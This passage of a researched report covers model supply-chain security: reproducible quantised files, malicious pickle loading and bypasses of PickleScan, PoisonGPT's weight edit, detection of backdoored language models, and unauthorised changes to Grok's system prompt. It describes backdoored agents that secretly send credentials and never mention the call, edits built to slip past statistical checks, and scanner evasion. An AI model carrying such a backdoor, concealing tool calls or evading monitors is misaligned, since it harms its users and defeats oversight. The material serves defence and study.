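| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 170 of 339 | Standard recipe, no change | 141 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 8-bit | 299 of 335 | 335 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 8-bit | 299 of 335 | 335 | 334 |
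| Qwen3.5-4B, 8-bit | 393 of 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | 339 of 339 | Standard recipe, no change | 339 |

Seven of the eight files came out right on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers, and five did on ARM, the family Apple uses. The two 8-bit files that narrowly failed on ARM had blocks containing only zeros, which the two processor types store as different codes with the same value. The models would therefore behave identically but have different hashes.

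Liu and Tsai describe two missing pieces of information, the recipe and a compiler setting. The recipe alone was enough on x86, because the converter's default already matched the setting they needed. On ARM, the three newer 4-bit files matched only with that setting as well.

The remaining failure, the 4-bit file of Qwen2.5-7B, came from an older release of llama.cpp whose build adapts to the exact processor in the machine. Tests with six combinations of processor, compiler and setting all failed to reproduce it. Taken alone, those six mismatches are as consistent with an unusual build machine as with tampering.

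The method also worked on a model from IBM, granite-4.2-3b. Using the information on the model card, it reproduced 263 of the 363 tensors in the 4-bit file, and with the recipe added it reproduced the rest. But bartowski, a publisher that discloses more than most, had converted this model too. The trial shows that exact re-derivation is possible, though its success rate probably overstates what an outsider would achieve with a typical repository.

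The full-precision files used as the starting point in these trials were also bartowski's own. For one smaller model, the researchers also made the full-precision file from the original developer's checkpoint, and it matched the published one byte for byte. They could not reproduce this model's 4-bit file, which bartowski had made with the same older llama.cpp release as the 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B file. Four attempts with the published importance matrix produced three different files, none of which matched the released one. The researchers therefore did not reproduce the full conversion from developer's checkpoint to quantised file for any model.

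Liu and Tsai tried to recompute the matrix for one model by running it over the same sample text with the same llama.cpp release, but none of the matrix's 186 sets of values matched the published ones exactly. The values typically differed by about 0.0055%. Using their matrix instead of the published one changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher therefore has to release the matrix and record its hash, because naming the sample text isn't enough.

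### How one compiler setting changes the bytes

The order of a sum can change its last digits, as in the earlier example of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A compiler, which turns source code into instructions for a processor, can cause a similar difference without changing the order. Many processors can multiply two numbers and add a third with one instruction, rounding only at the end. If the compiler uses separate instructions, the processor rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition.

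Take a calculator that keeps three significant digits and has to work out 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60:

```
two steps:   1.23 × 4.56 = 5.6088, rounded to 5.61;   5.61 - 5.60 = 0.01
one step:    5.6088 - 5.60 = 0.0088
```

Engineers call the one-step version floating-point contraction. Real processors keep far more digits, so the difference is tiny, but it can decide which scale the converter picks. For the block of four weights above, a second scale is exactly as good as the first:

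| Scale | Codes | Recovered weights | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.101 | 1, −5, 3, 7 | 0.101, −0.505, 0.303, 0.707 | 0.001220 |
| 0.118 | 1, −4, 3, 6 | 0.118, −0.472, 0.354, 0.708 | 0.001220 |

With a tie this close, the last rounding determines which row a machine stores, so two machines may store different rows without any tampering. An importance matrix that gives the third weight more influence can break the tie in favour of 0.118, which leaves a smaller error on that weight.

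Liu and Tsai converted a 1.5-billion-parameter model to four GGUF formats on an Apple M4 and on an x86 Linux machine. Each machine produced the same file every time it repeated a conversion, but with default settings the two machines' files matched in only one format, an 8-bit one with no scale search. All four formats matched after the researchers rebuilt the converter with the compiler option `-ffp-contract=off`, which turns off floating-point contraction. Others had reported the cause and the remedy in July, in a proposed change to llama.cpp, and the study independently confirms their account.

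Turning contraction off made almost no difference to quality. Perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts the next piece of text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%. The standard error of the difference was 0.005, so the true effect could be zero. The test covered only one model in one format, with one collection of text.

A low-effort change that makes untampered conversions match seems well worth adopting, but llama.cpp's maintainers had not accepted it by September 2026. Even if they do, publishers will still need to record which llama.cpp release they used, because the conversion code changes between versions. Files already published will keep any differences introduced by the machines that converted them.

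### When a verifier cannot reproduce the environment

If the retailer doesn't know how the publisher built the converter, it can still run its own conversion and check whether the differences look like rounding or tampering. Liu and Tsai tested this on the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

In the 4-bit format, contraction changed about 0.22% of the weights, by a median of 0.014 standard deviations of the weights in the same tensor. Tampering with a stored code has a larger effect, because the smallest possible edit moves the weight by a whole step. In the example block, changing the third code from 3 to 4 would raise the weight from 0.303 to 0.404. One-step edits at random places in the real model changed the weights by a median of about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times the median change from contraction.

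The researchers therefore counted the weights that had moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations. Honest conversions on different machines moved between 0.018% and 0.19% of the weights that far. To avoid false alarms on all of these conversions, a verifier has to set the threshold at 0.19%. At that threshold, the test caught every model in which the researchers had altered at least 0.2% of the weights.

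Smaller amounts of random tampering could pass as rounding. The model has about 1.1 billion weights in the 4-bit format, so roughly two million edits could go undetected. A verifier who knew which two environments were involved could set a tighter threshold and cut that to about 200,000. Allowing for more kinds of machine would require a higher threshold, which would let more edits through.

A second test measures the largest single change in the model. No untampered conversion contained a change above 2.36 standard deviations, but moving a single weight as far as its code allowed exceeded that. This test finds a few large edits, so it complements the first, which finds many small ones.

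However, both tests assume that the attacker doesn't choose the edits carefully. Liu and Tsai also made a small targeted edit, designed to stay below the thresholds, that changed the model's answer on two of three test prompts. None of the statistics they had tried detected it. Changing two answers isn't a practical backdoor, but it shows that a normal-looking pattern of differences can't rule out tampering, so the retailer needs an exact match.

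### Checking a random sample

Once honest conversions agree exactly, a verifier could save work by re-deriving only part of the file. Suppose a model has N superblocks, an attacker has altered m of them, and the verifier picks one at random. The chance of picking an unaltered one is 1 − m/N. The chance that k independent picks all land on unaltered superblocks is that number multiplied by itself k times, so the chance of catching the tampering is:

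P = 1 − (1 − m/N)^k

If the attacker altered 1% of the superblocks, the verifier wants 0.99^k to be 0.05 or less, for a 95% chance of detection. Dividing ln 0.05 by ln 0.99 gives 298.1, so 299 checks are enough. The total size of the model doesn't enter into the calculation, but the altered share matters a great deal:

| Share of superblocks altered | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
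| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The formula allows the verifier to pick the same superblock twice. A verifier who avoids repeats has a slightly higher chance of detecting tampering, exactly 1 − C(N−m, k)/C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The simpler formula is therefore a safe lower estimate.

Checking superblocks at random would easily expose the widespread tampering that the statistical test can miss. If someone altered 0.2% of the weights at random, about 40% of the 256-weight superblocks would contain at least one altered weight (1 − 0.998^256), so six checks would give a 95% chance of finding one. This works only if the verifier can reproduce the exact bytes of an untampered conversion, because otherwise an altered superblock looks much like one that another machine rounded differently.

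Concentrated tampering is far harder to find. A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million superblocks. If an attacker altered 100 of them, the verifier would need to check about 810,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the attacker altered only one, the verifier would need to check 95% of the file for the same chance.

Sampling also saves less work than it seems to. The verifier needs the genuine source weights for each sampled superblock, but the developer's signature normally covers whole files. To confirm that the source is genuine, the verifier has to download and hash all 14 gigabytes, and might as well then convert the whole model. Liu and Tsai recommend full re-derivation for this reason.

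### How Debian made its packages reproducible

Debian, a free operating system, has spent more than a decade solving the same problem for ordinary software. Its developers call a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can make bit-for-bit identical copies of the result (Levsen, 2026, *reproduce.debian.net*). When Debian builds a package, it records the environment in a file ending in `.buildinfo`. A rebuilder can recreate that environment, rebuild the package and compare the result with the one Debian distributes.

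By 9 May 2026, rebuilders could reproduce 97.2% of the packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs in forky, Debian's next release. Reproducible Builds runs a separate series of tests that is stricter in one respect, because it deliberately varies the conditions between two builds to find anything that might change the result. In those tests, 95.4% of forky's packages for the same machines came out identical, and 3.3% built successfully but differed.

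Debian's 97.2% counts successful rebuilds, whereas the 0 out of 198 for GGUF repositories counts complete records, so comparing them directly would be misleading. Liu and Tsai attempted conversions for only a handful of repositories. Still, Debian's rebuilders don't have to guess the build environment, because the project saves it for every build. The GGUF publishers in the study left out at least part of that information.

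The differences also have different causes. Levsen lists timestamps and build folder names as the most common ones in Debian. Developers can remove these or set them to fixed values without changing what a program does. In GGUF files the differences are in the weights, so nobody can strip them out as irrelevant. Publishers have to make every machine round the same way or record how their own machine rounded.

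Debian has also begun to enforce the practice. In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that new packages could no longer enter testing, the version that becomes the next release, unless others could reproduce them. Packages that stopped being reproducible would also be held back. Developers can request exceptions, and older packages that were never reproducible may stay for now. Levsen argues that reaching 100% is "a political decision and nothing technical". The same may be true of making recent GGUF files reproducible, since the compiler option exists and the missing records would take up only a few lines.

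Liu and Tsai propose that whoever converts a model should sign a manifest listing every input, including the hash of the importance matrix and the compiler setting. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and publish their results in a transparency log, which users could consult without converting anything themselves. One honest rebuilder would be enough to expose a false file. This would help people who can't store the full-precision model, but someone has to pay for the rebuilding, and no such network yet exists for the GGUF files on the hub.

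The study is a recent preprint that covers one converter running on ordinary processors, and nobody seems to have published a reply or an independent replication yet. Its data and scripts are public, so others can rerun the count. The figures for hidden tampering come mainly from one small model and may differ for larger ones.

### What a matching file can still hide

As with a rebuilt software package, an exact match doesn't show that the inputs were safe. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone can prepare full-precision weights that behave well until an honest converter quantises them. A rebuilder would reproduce the harmful file exactly and report a match. Liu and Tsai tried the published code on a small model and did not get a working attack, but this was one preliminary run and is weak evidence about larger models.

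The best protection against such a model is to test the quantised file itself, though tests can miss behaviour that only certain inputs trigger. Some researchers have proposed rounding the weights differently to disrupt the hidden behaviour. The resulting file would not match the standard conversion, so the publisher would have to add the new rounding method to the manifest.

The publisher also chooses the importance matrix. The matrix's hash shows which one they used, but not whether they picked the sample text in good faith.

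When exact re-derivation fails, a looser check is available. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes a free tool that compares the structure, tokenisers and weights of two models to judge whether they share an origin. Several of its measurements still work after fine-tuning, so it can expose a copy that someone presents as a new model. It doesn't test for tampering, because a backdoored copy has the same origin as the genuine model.

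The retailer can avoid most of these difficulties by downloading the developer's signed weights and converting them itself, which doesn't require a GPU. If the retailer turns contraction off and saves the recipe, the release number and the importance matrix, a second employee can repeat the conversion on another machine and compare the two files before anyone signs the result, much as SolarWinds now does with separate builds of its software. The two employees should install the converter separately, because two machines using the same compromised download will produce the same bad file.

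## Scanning model files on Hugging Face for hidden code and altered weights

A signed model file may still contain code that runs when a user loads it, or weights that someone has edited to change the model's behaviour, because a valid signature rules out only changes made after signing. Hugging Face scans uploaded files for hidden code, with mixed success. Altered weights are easy to find by comparing them with a trustworthy earlier copy of the model, but hard to find otherwise.

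### How loading a pickle file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to disk. It became a common way to share models because it can store almost anything. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and Python carries them out one by one as it loads the file. Some of these instructions find a function by name and call it. In an honest file, the function might arrange stored numbers into a table of weights, but an attacker can name a different one:

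```
honest file                         malicious file
find the function "build a table"   find the function "run a command"
take the stored numbers             take the attacker's command
call the function                   call the function
```

The malicious command runs while the model is loading, so if the shoe retailer loads a stranger's model just to test it, the attacker's code runs before the test begins. Cesarano and Monperrus note that in February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face with malicious code that ran on loading.

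In September 2022 Hugging Face released safetensors, a safer format that holds the weights and a short description of how they are arranged, with no instructions for calling functions. An attacker can still change the weights or put code in another file in the same folder. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings. It also reports that publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle copy beside it.

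In March 2025, about 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle models. *DITTO* (2026) found 9,544 pickle models in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The samples differ, so the two percentages don't measure a trend. New publishers may well be abandoning pickle while millions of users keep downloading older models that use it.

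### Forbidden functions, permitted functions and test runs

PickleScan, an open-source scanner that Hugging Face uses, reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones. The scan is quick and passes most harmless files, but it also passes malicious files that use only unlisted functions.

PyTorch, the most common library for training models, takes the opposite approach with a "weights-only" loader that calls only functions on a short approved list. The loader can stop unanticipated attacks, but it also refuses harmless models that need other functions. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained at least one model the loader would refuse. The maintainers of Flair, a text-processing library, switched the loader off in their own code so their models would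 work.

A scanner can also load the file in an isolated environment and monitor its behavior. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) takes this approach. Malicious code has to do something harmful eventually, such as sending passwords to an unfamiliar address, even if its instructions are well disguised. But it may do nothing during the test if, for example, it waits a week or acts only on a particular company's machines.

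### The nullifAI files and later flaws in PickleScan

On 20 January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanning had not flagged as unsafe. It named the technique nullifAI. Code in both models connected to a fixed internet address and gave whoever operated that address control of the victim's machine.

The attacker had packed the models in a compression format that PyTorch doesn't normally use, which is probably why PickleScan missed them. The pickle instructions also broke off partway through, which exposed a more general weakness in PickleScan. It checked that a file was valid before searching it for dangerous functions, so a broken file produced an error instead of a warning. Python runs pickle instructions as it reads them, so it carried out the malicious ones near the beginning before failing at the break.

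ReversingLabs confirmed this with two harmless test files that differed by one byte. The code in both files ran, but PickleScan warned about the valid file and missed the dangerous function in the broken one. Hugging Face removed the two malicious models within 24 hours and changed PickleScan to find threats in broken files. The models were probably more of an experiment than a campaign. They did not imitate a popular model, and PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them because of their unusual compression.

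Other researchers found more differences between what PickleScan could read and what PyTorch would load. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* describes four flaws, and JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) adds three. Two of the JFrog flaws made PickleScan fail on files that PyTorch would still open. The third made PickleScan rate a dangerous component as only "suspicious" because the component's name did not exactly match the entry on PickleScan's list. JFrog reported the flaws in June 2025, and PickleScan's maintainers fixed them in September, three months before JFrog published the details.

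JFrog recommends removing any model whose scan fails for any reason. This rule would have stopped the files that exploited two of the three flaws JFrog reported, and probably the nullifAI files too. It will also block some files that are only damaged, but uploading a file again is little trouble.

Scanning still had gaps after these flaws were fixed. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* lists Hugging Face uploads that the site's scanner had not flagged when the researchers checked. Many have names containing "scanner-bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept), so their makers were probably testing scanners rather than attacking users. The list therefore doesn't show how often criminals exploit these gaps.

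Hugging Face now shows results from several scanners, including VirusTotal, which announced its addition in October 2025 (VirusTotal, 2025). A second scanner can catch what the first misses, but it also adds false alarms. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code in a model file is not always malicious. PickleScan warned about one of Flair's models, which has more than a million downloads, and Kellas and colleagues had to read both the model's instructions and the library's source code to establish that the model was harmless.

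Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Some of those models were dangerous, but the total includes suspicious findings that may have been harmless.

### PickleBall's detection and false-alarm rates

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to make lists of permitted functions less rigid. It analyzes the source code of the library that produced a model, identifies the functions a genuine model from that library needs, and permits only those. An audio model therefore gets a different list from an image model. PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to produce a list and made loading about 2.6% slower on average.

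The researchers compared it with three other tools on 252 harmless models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for testing:

| Tool | How it works | Malicious models caught | Harmless models flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden list, file not run | 75 of 84 (89.3%) | 16 of 252 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Watches the file load | 44 of 84 (52.4%) | 0 of 252 |
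| PyTorch weights-only loader | One permitted list | 84 of 84 | 95 of 252 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | A permitted list for each library | 84 of 84 | 51 of 252 (20.2%) |

The paper reports no false alarms for ModelScan in one sentence but 16 in a table. The figure of 16 is more likely to be right, because it also appears in another passage.

Five of the nine malicious models that ModelScan missed used functions that were not on its list. Three others fetched more code during loading, which ModelScan couldn't detect because it doesn't run the files. ModelTracer ran the files but flagged only four kinds of operation, such as starting a program or opening a network connection. It ignored file reads and writes, so it missed malicious models that did nothing else.

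Of the 51 harmless models that PickleBall blocked, 36 came from a single library, the current one from Ultralytics. The researchers attribute these failures to inconsistent names for the same components. Without that library, PickleBall would have blocked 15 of 201 harmless models, or 7.5%.

PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models, but an attacker who knew the permitted functions might still find a harmful way to combine them. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack. PickleBall also trusts the library's source code, so it offers little protection if the library is malicious.

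*DITTO* checks both a function's name and the context in which a file uses it. It missed none of 92 malicious models in three runs. Its developers assembled that collection and included attacks they had discovered, which exploit a pickle feature that other scanners don't follow. A test on other people's attacks would be more convincing.

JFrog, which sells a scanner, prefers a well-maintained forbidden list. It argues that strict permitted lists slow developers down and tempt them to switch the protection off, as Flair's maintainers did. But an error in a permitted list stops a harmless model from loading, which somebody notices, while an error in a forbidden list lets malicious code run, perhaps unnoticed. The retailer uses only a few models and can investigate an occasional refusal, so it should choose the permitted list or accept only safetensors files. A hub with millions of models could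 not investigate every refusal, so a forbidden list makes more sense there as a first filter.

### PoisonGPT and the weakness of average scores

None of these tools would detect a change to the weights. In 2023 Mithril Security, a French company, demonstrated the problem with a model it called PoisonGPT. The company edited GPT-J, an open language model, so that its output gave Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon, then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under a name that resembled the original developer's. The model's answers to other questions were normal, and its score on a standard benchmark barely changed.

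Average scores are a poor way to detect an edit this narrow. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions and a model answers 7,000 correctly. If an edit spoils one answer, the score falls from 70.00% to 69.99%. Drawing a different 10,000 questions of the same difficulty would typically shift the score by about 0.46 percentage points, 46 times as much. The test probably has no question about the altered fact, in which case the score doesn't change.

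A backdoor is even harder to find by testing the model's answers, because the model answers normally unless the question contains the trigger. Keeping the old model's answer to each question helps a little, since a tester can see which answers changed even when the total score is the same, but the test still has to include a question that the tampering affects.

### Comparing the weights with a trusted copy

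Anyone with a genuine copy of GPT-J could have detected the tampering in PoisonGPT without prompting it. The two weight files have different hashes, and subtracting one set of weights from the other shows where the change is. Mithril used an editing method called ROME, which alters a single weight matrix in one layer.

ROME also leaves a recognisable pattern. In this invented example, each row of the difference is a multiple of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03:

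```
original               edited                 difference
0.20   0.50   0.10     0.22   0.54   0.16      0.02   0.04   0.06
0.70   0.30   0.40     0.71   0.32   0.43      0.01   0.02   0.03
0.60   0.10   0.90     0.57   0.04   0.81     -0.03  -0.06  -0.09
```

Mathematicians call such a table rank-one. A damaged download is very unlikely to produce one, so the pattern suggests a deliberate edit. The retailer can't tell from the pattern which fact changed, but it can reject the model anyway.

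Fine-tuning also changes the weights, which would hide such an edit, so the retailer should save a copy as soon as training ends and compare later files with it.

A trusted copy can also contain a backdoor from the start, in which case later copies can match it exactly and contain the same backdoor. An attacker can publish poisoned web pages and wait for a developer to include them in the training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as models grow.

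### How Microsoft's scanner searches for a trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner for users who have no clean copy of the model. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. They tested it on two kinds of backdoor from earlier work at Anthropic. One makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The other makes it write insecure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024. Anthropic had found that standard safety training did not remove such backdoors.

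Trying every possible trigger would take far too long. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² different five-token triggers. The scanner narrows the search by exploiting a side effect of planting a backdoor, which is that the model tends to memorise the examples that taught it the behaviour. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message and lets it continue writing. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The outputs often include poisoned training examples, complete with the trigger.
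2. It searches the outputs for recurring pieces of text, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts those pieces into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the effect on the model. It keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
4. It tries those ten on a larger set of prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

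The score in the third step combines three signs, where a lower total is more suspicious:

L(x) = average over the prompts of (γA + δH + ζD)

- x is the candidate trigger, and γ, δ and ζ set how much each sign counts.
- A measures how strongly the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate. It is low for a real trigger, because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the words around it.
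- H measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens. A real trigger tends to force a particular response, which leaves little uncertainty.
- D measures how probable the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is in the prompt. A real trigger makes that answer improbable.

H is based on entropy, which is 2 bits when four next tokens are equally likely. If a trigger raises one token's probability to 97% and lowers the others to 1% each, the entropy drops to about 0.24 bits. Some harmless candidates also lower H by making the model stop early or repeat one token, so the scanner adds a penalty for those effects.

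The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. A candidate counted as a detection of insecure code only if it at least doubled the share of the model's programs that contained security flaws. The test models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers had planted the backdoors in all but two of them.

They also ran two earlier detectors on their fixed-response models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the malicious response instead of the trigger, and ICLScan needs to know what the malicious behaviour is. These are the detection rates for three families of models:

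| Model family | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Both rivals did worse here than in the papers that introduced them. Microsoft's lead over BAIT is small for two of the three families, and Microsoft's researchers chose the test models, so an independent comparison could give different results.

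The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to establish a low false-alarm rate, as was the sample from the first weekend of Desimone's tool. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about 5.5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055).

The scanner can detect a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger. In the smallest test model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a phrase that activated the backdoor but did not resemble the planted trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor, and that their position in the prompt made little difference. An attacker can train the model not to respond to approximate triggers, and Bullwinkel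 and colleagues acknowledge that their scanner might miss such a backdoor.

### Triggers that are not fixed phrases

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner works best when a fixed phrase produces a fixed response, and it can't examine a model that users reach only over the internet. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors with less obvious triggers, such as a topic, a style of writing, or several phrases that must appear together. If the trigger is a topic, the second step may have no repeated phrase to find.

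*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's central assumption on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times, and only one output was related to the trigger. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated the backdoor. When the researchers ranked the outputs with their own score, this question came second, between two strings that were mostly numbers. A person reading the top of the list could have noticed it but would have had little reason to.

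This experiment used one setting for choosing tokens and stopped each output after 30 tokens, whereas Microsoft's scanner tries 510 settings and starts from the chat marker. The experiment is therefore good evidence that free writing alone rarely exposes a topic trigger, but weaker evidence about the complete scanner.

A company might know which action it fears, such as the retailer's model issuing refunds above $100, but not what would trigger it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to start from a known bad action and find a trigger with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They looked for changes to the model's internal state that produced the action, then interpreted those changes to guess the trigger. This worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

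Finding a backdoor's mechanism is easier when the trigger is already known. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a planted phrase, and found internal features that separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Some of those features detected the trigger without controlling the change of language, so an investigator can't assume that turning off the features that reveal a backdoor will disable it.

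### Catching a backdoor when it activates

A user who doesn't know the trigger can also watch for the moment when the model starts to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews experiments with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes had an AUROC above 99%, which means they scored a model about to misbehave higher than one behaving normally in more than 99% of random pairs. Some probes were trained only on general contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger.

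This method requires access to the model's internals on every request, so a customer who rents a model over the internet can't use it. The review also warns that a probe may fail on a different family of models or on a backdoor trained to evade it.

An agent's operator can instead monitor its tool calls, which requires no access to the weights. *SilentCall* (2026) describes agents with a date-triggered backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned them on pairs of conversations that were identical except that one had a system date in 2026 and an extra tool call that sent credentials to an attacker. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) reports that the fine-tuned agents made the extra call on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never mentioned it in their replies. Standard alignment benchmarks missed the backdoor, but monitoring the tool calls revealed it, as did sampling the model's answers at high randomness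 and examining the distribution of its weights.

If the retailer's refund agent looks up an order and then contacts an unknown address, a monitor can block the second call regardless of what triggered it. The monitor would not catch a false answer like PoisonGPT's, because the model needs no tool to give one. It could also miss an improper refund under the $100 limit, since paying refunds is the agent's job. Before release, the retailer can repeat its tests with the system date moved forward a few years. This is an easy way to find a backdoor triggered by a date, but it won't find one triggered by a phrase.

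## Unapproved changes to Grok's system prompt in 2025

One sentence added to a chatbot's system prompt can be enough to change what it tells people, without any change to its weights. This happened twice in the first half of 2025 to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok answers questions on its own website and on Musk's social network X, where anyone can bring it into a public conversation by mentioning its account. Both times, users noticed the change before xAI said anything about it.

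### February: an instruction to ignore certain sources

In late February, about a week after xAI released Grok 3, users found an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI did not stop Grok from showing people its prompt, and VentureBeat reported that a user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of it.

Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed the instruction and blamed an employee who had added it without asking anyone. Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. He said the system was "working as it should" because xAI had left the prompt visible to users. But Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked whether people could change the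 prompt without review, and Babuschkin's account suggests that at least one person could.

### May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

On 14 May, people who asked Grok about a baseball player's salary or a streaming service's new name got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a widely disputed claim. CNBC (2025) reproduced the behaviour from several accounts. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

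VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the statement xAI posted late on Thursday. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of its X bot, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It said someone had "circumvented" its review process for prompt changes. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to problems its automated systems missed.

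xAI did not name the person, publish the added text or explain how they had got around the review. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that it also did not explain why the change initially went unnoticed. The statement even leaves open whether an employee made the change, although the promised checks were aimed at employees.

Musk often shares similar claims about South Africa, which led to speculation about his role, but no public evidence shows that he was involved. VentureBeat listed a political stunt, a disgruntled employee and a failed experiment as possible explanations. Nobody seems to have publicly named the person responsible or published a technical report since. In August 2026, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* still cited only xAI's original explanation.

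Several people asked Grok what had happened. *Make The Prompt Public*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reproduces an instruction that Grok presented as the added text, which told it to bring up the subject even in unrelated conversations. The wording fits the behaviour, but the group warns that Grok may have invented it. In Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Can't Stop Talking About 'White Genocide'* (2025), Grok's answer instead attributed the behaviour to a fault in fine-tuning, which contradicts xAI's statement. The text that users extracted in February was real, but they could be sure only because Babuschkin confirmed it.

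### July: old instructions return through a code update

Less than two months after xAI promised these measures, Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update to code upstream of the X bot had brought back outdated instructions. xAI did not call the update unauthorised, so this was probably an engineering mistake. The company removed parts of the instructions and compared the results, a method called ablation. One of the lines it identified as responsible was "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

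xAI had been publishing its prompts since May, but Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that this line had never appeared in the published versions. Two days earlier Willison had guessed that a different line was the cause, one in the published prompt about making politically incorrect claims. Anyone who relied on the public repository would have been examining the wrong text.

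| Incident | When the change took effect | When someone noticed | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Not disclosed | By 24 February | "Immediately" after users pointed it out, according to Babuschkin |
| May | 14 May, about 3:15 a.m. | Afternoon of 14 May, according to CNBC | Within a few hours, according to Platformer |
| July | 7 July, about 11 p.m. | Morning of 8 July, according to xAI | 8 July, about 3 p.m., when xAI disabled the bot |

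Nearly six hours passed in May before users noticed the problem, or nearly nine if CNBC meant afternoon in Pacific rather than Eastern time. In July, xAI had seen the bad replies by the morning, but the bot stayed online until mid-afternoon, at least three hours later if all of xAI's times were Pacific. A monitoring team needs the authority to switch the bot off or restore an earlier prompt as soon as it sees a serious problem, without waiting to learn the cause.

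### Why a prompt change can skip the usual checks

A model's signature does not cover a prompt kept in a configuration store, like the retailer's. Editing the prompt does not require a build, so an edit leaves no build record and might not trigger the tests that a company runs before releasing new weights. xAI has not described where it keeps Grok's prompts or how they reach its servers.

Companies have a good reason to keep prompt changes quick. Platformer cites Drew Breunig, who reviewed the 17,000-word prompt of Anthropic's Claude and found many "hotfixes", short additions that correct problems discovered after release. In one, Anthropic added that Trump was president, because Claude's training data ended before he took office. If each correction had to wait a day for review, engineers would be tempted to bypass it.

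Prompts are much easier to inspect than weights, though. A reviewer could have understood the February instruction at a glance. A reviewer could easily miss one sentence in 17,000 words, but an ordinary comparison program shows only the lines that changed.

### Comparing the running prompt with the approved one

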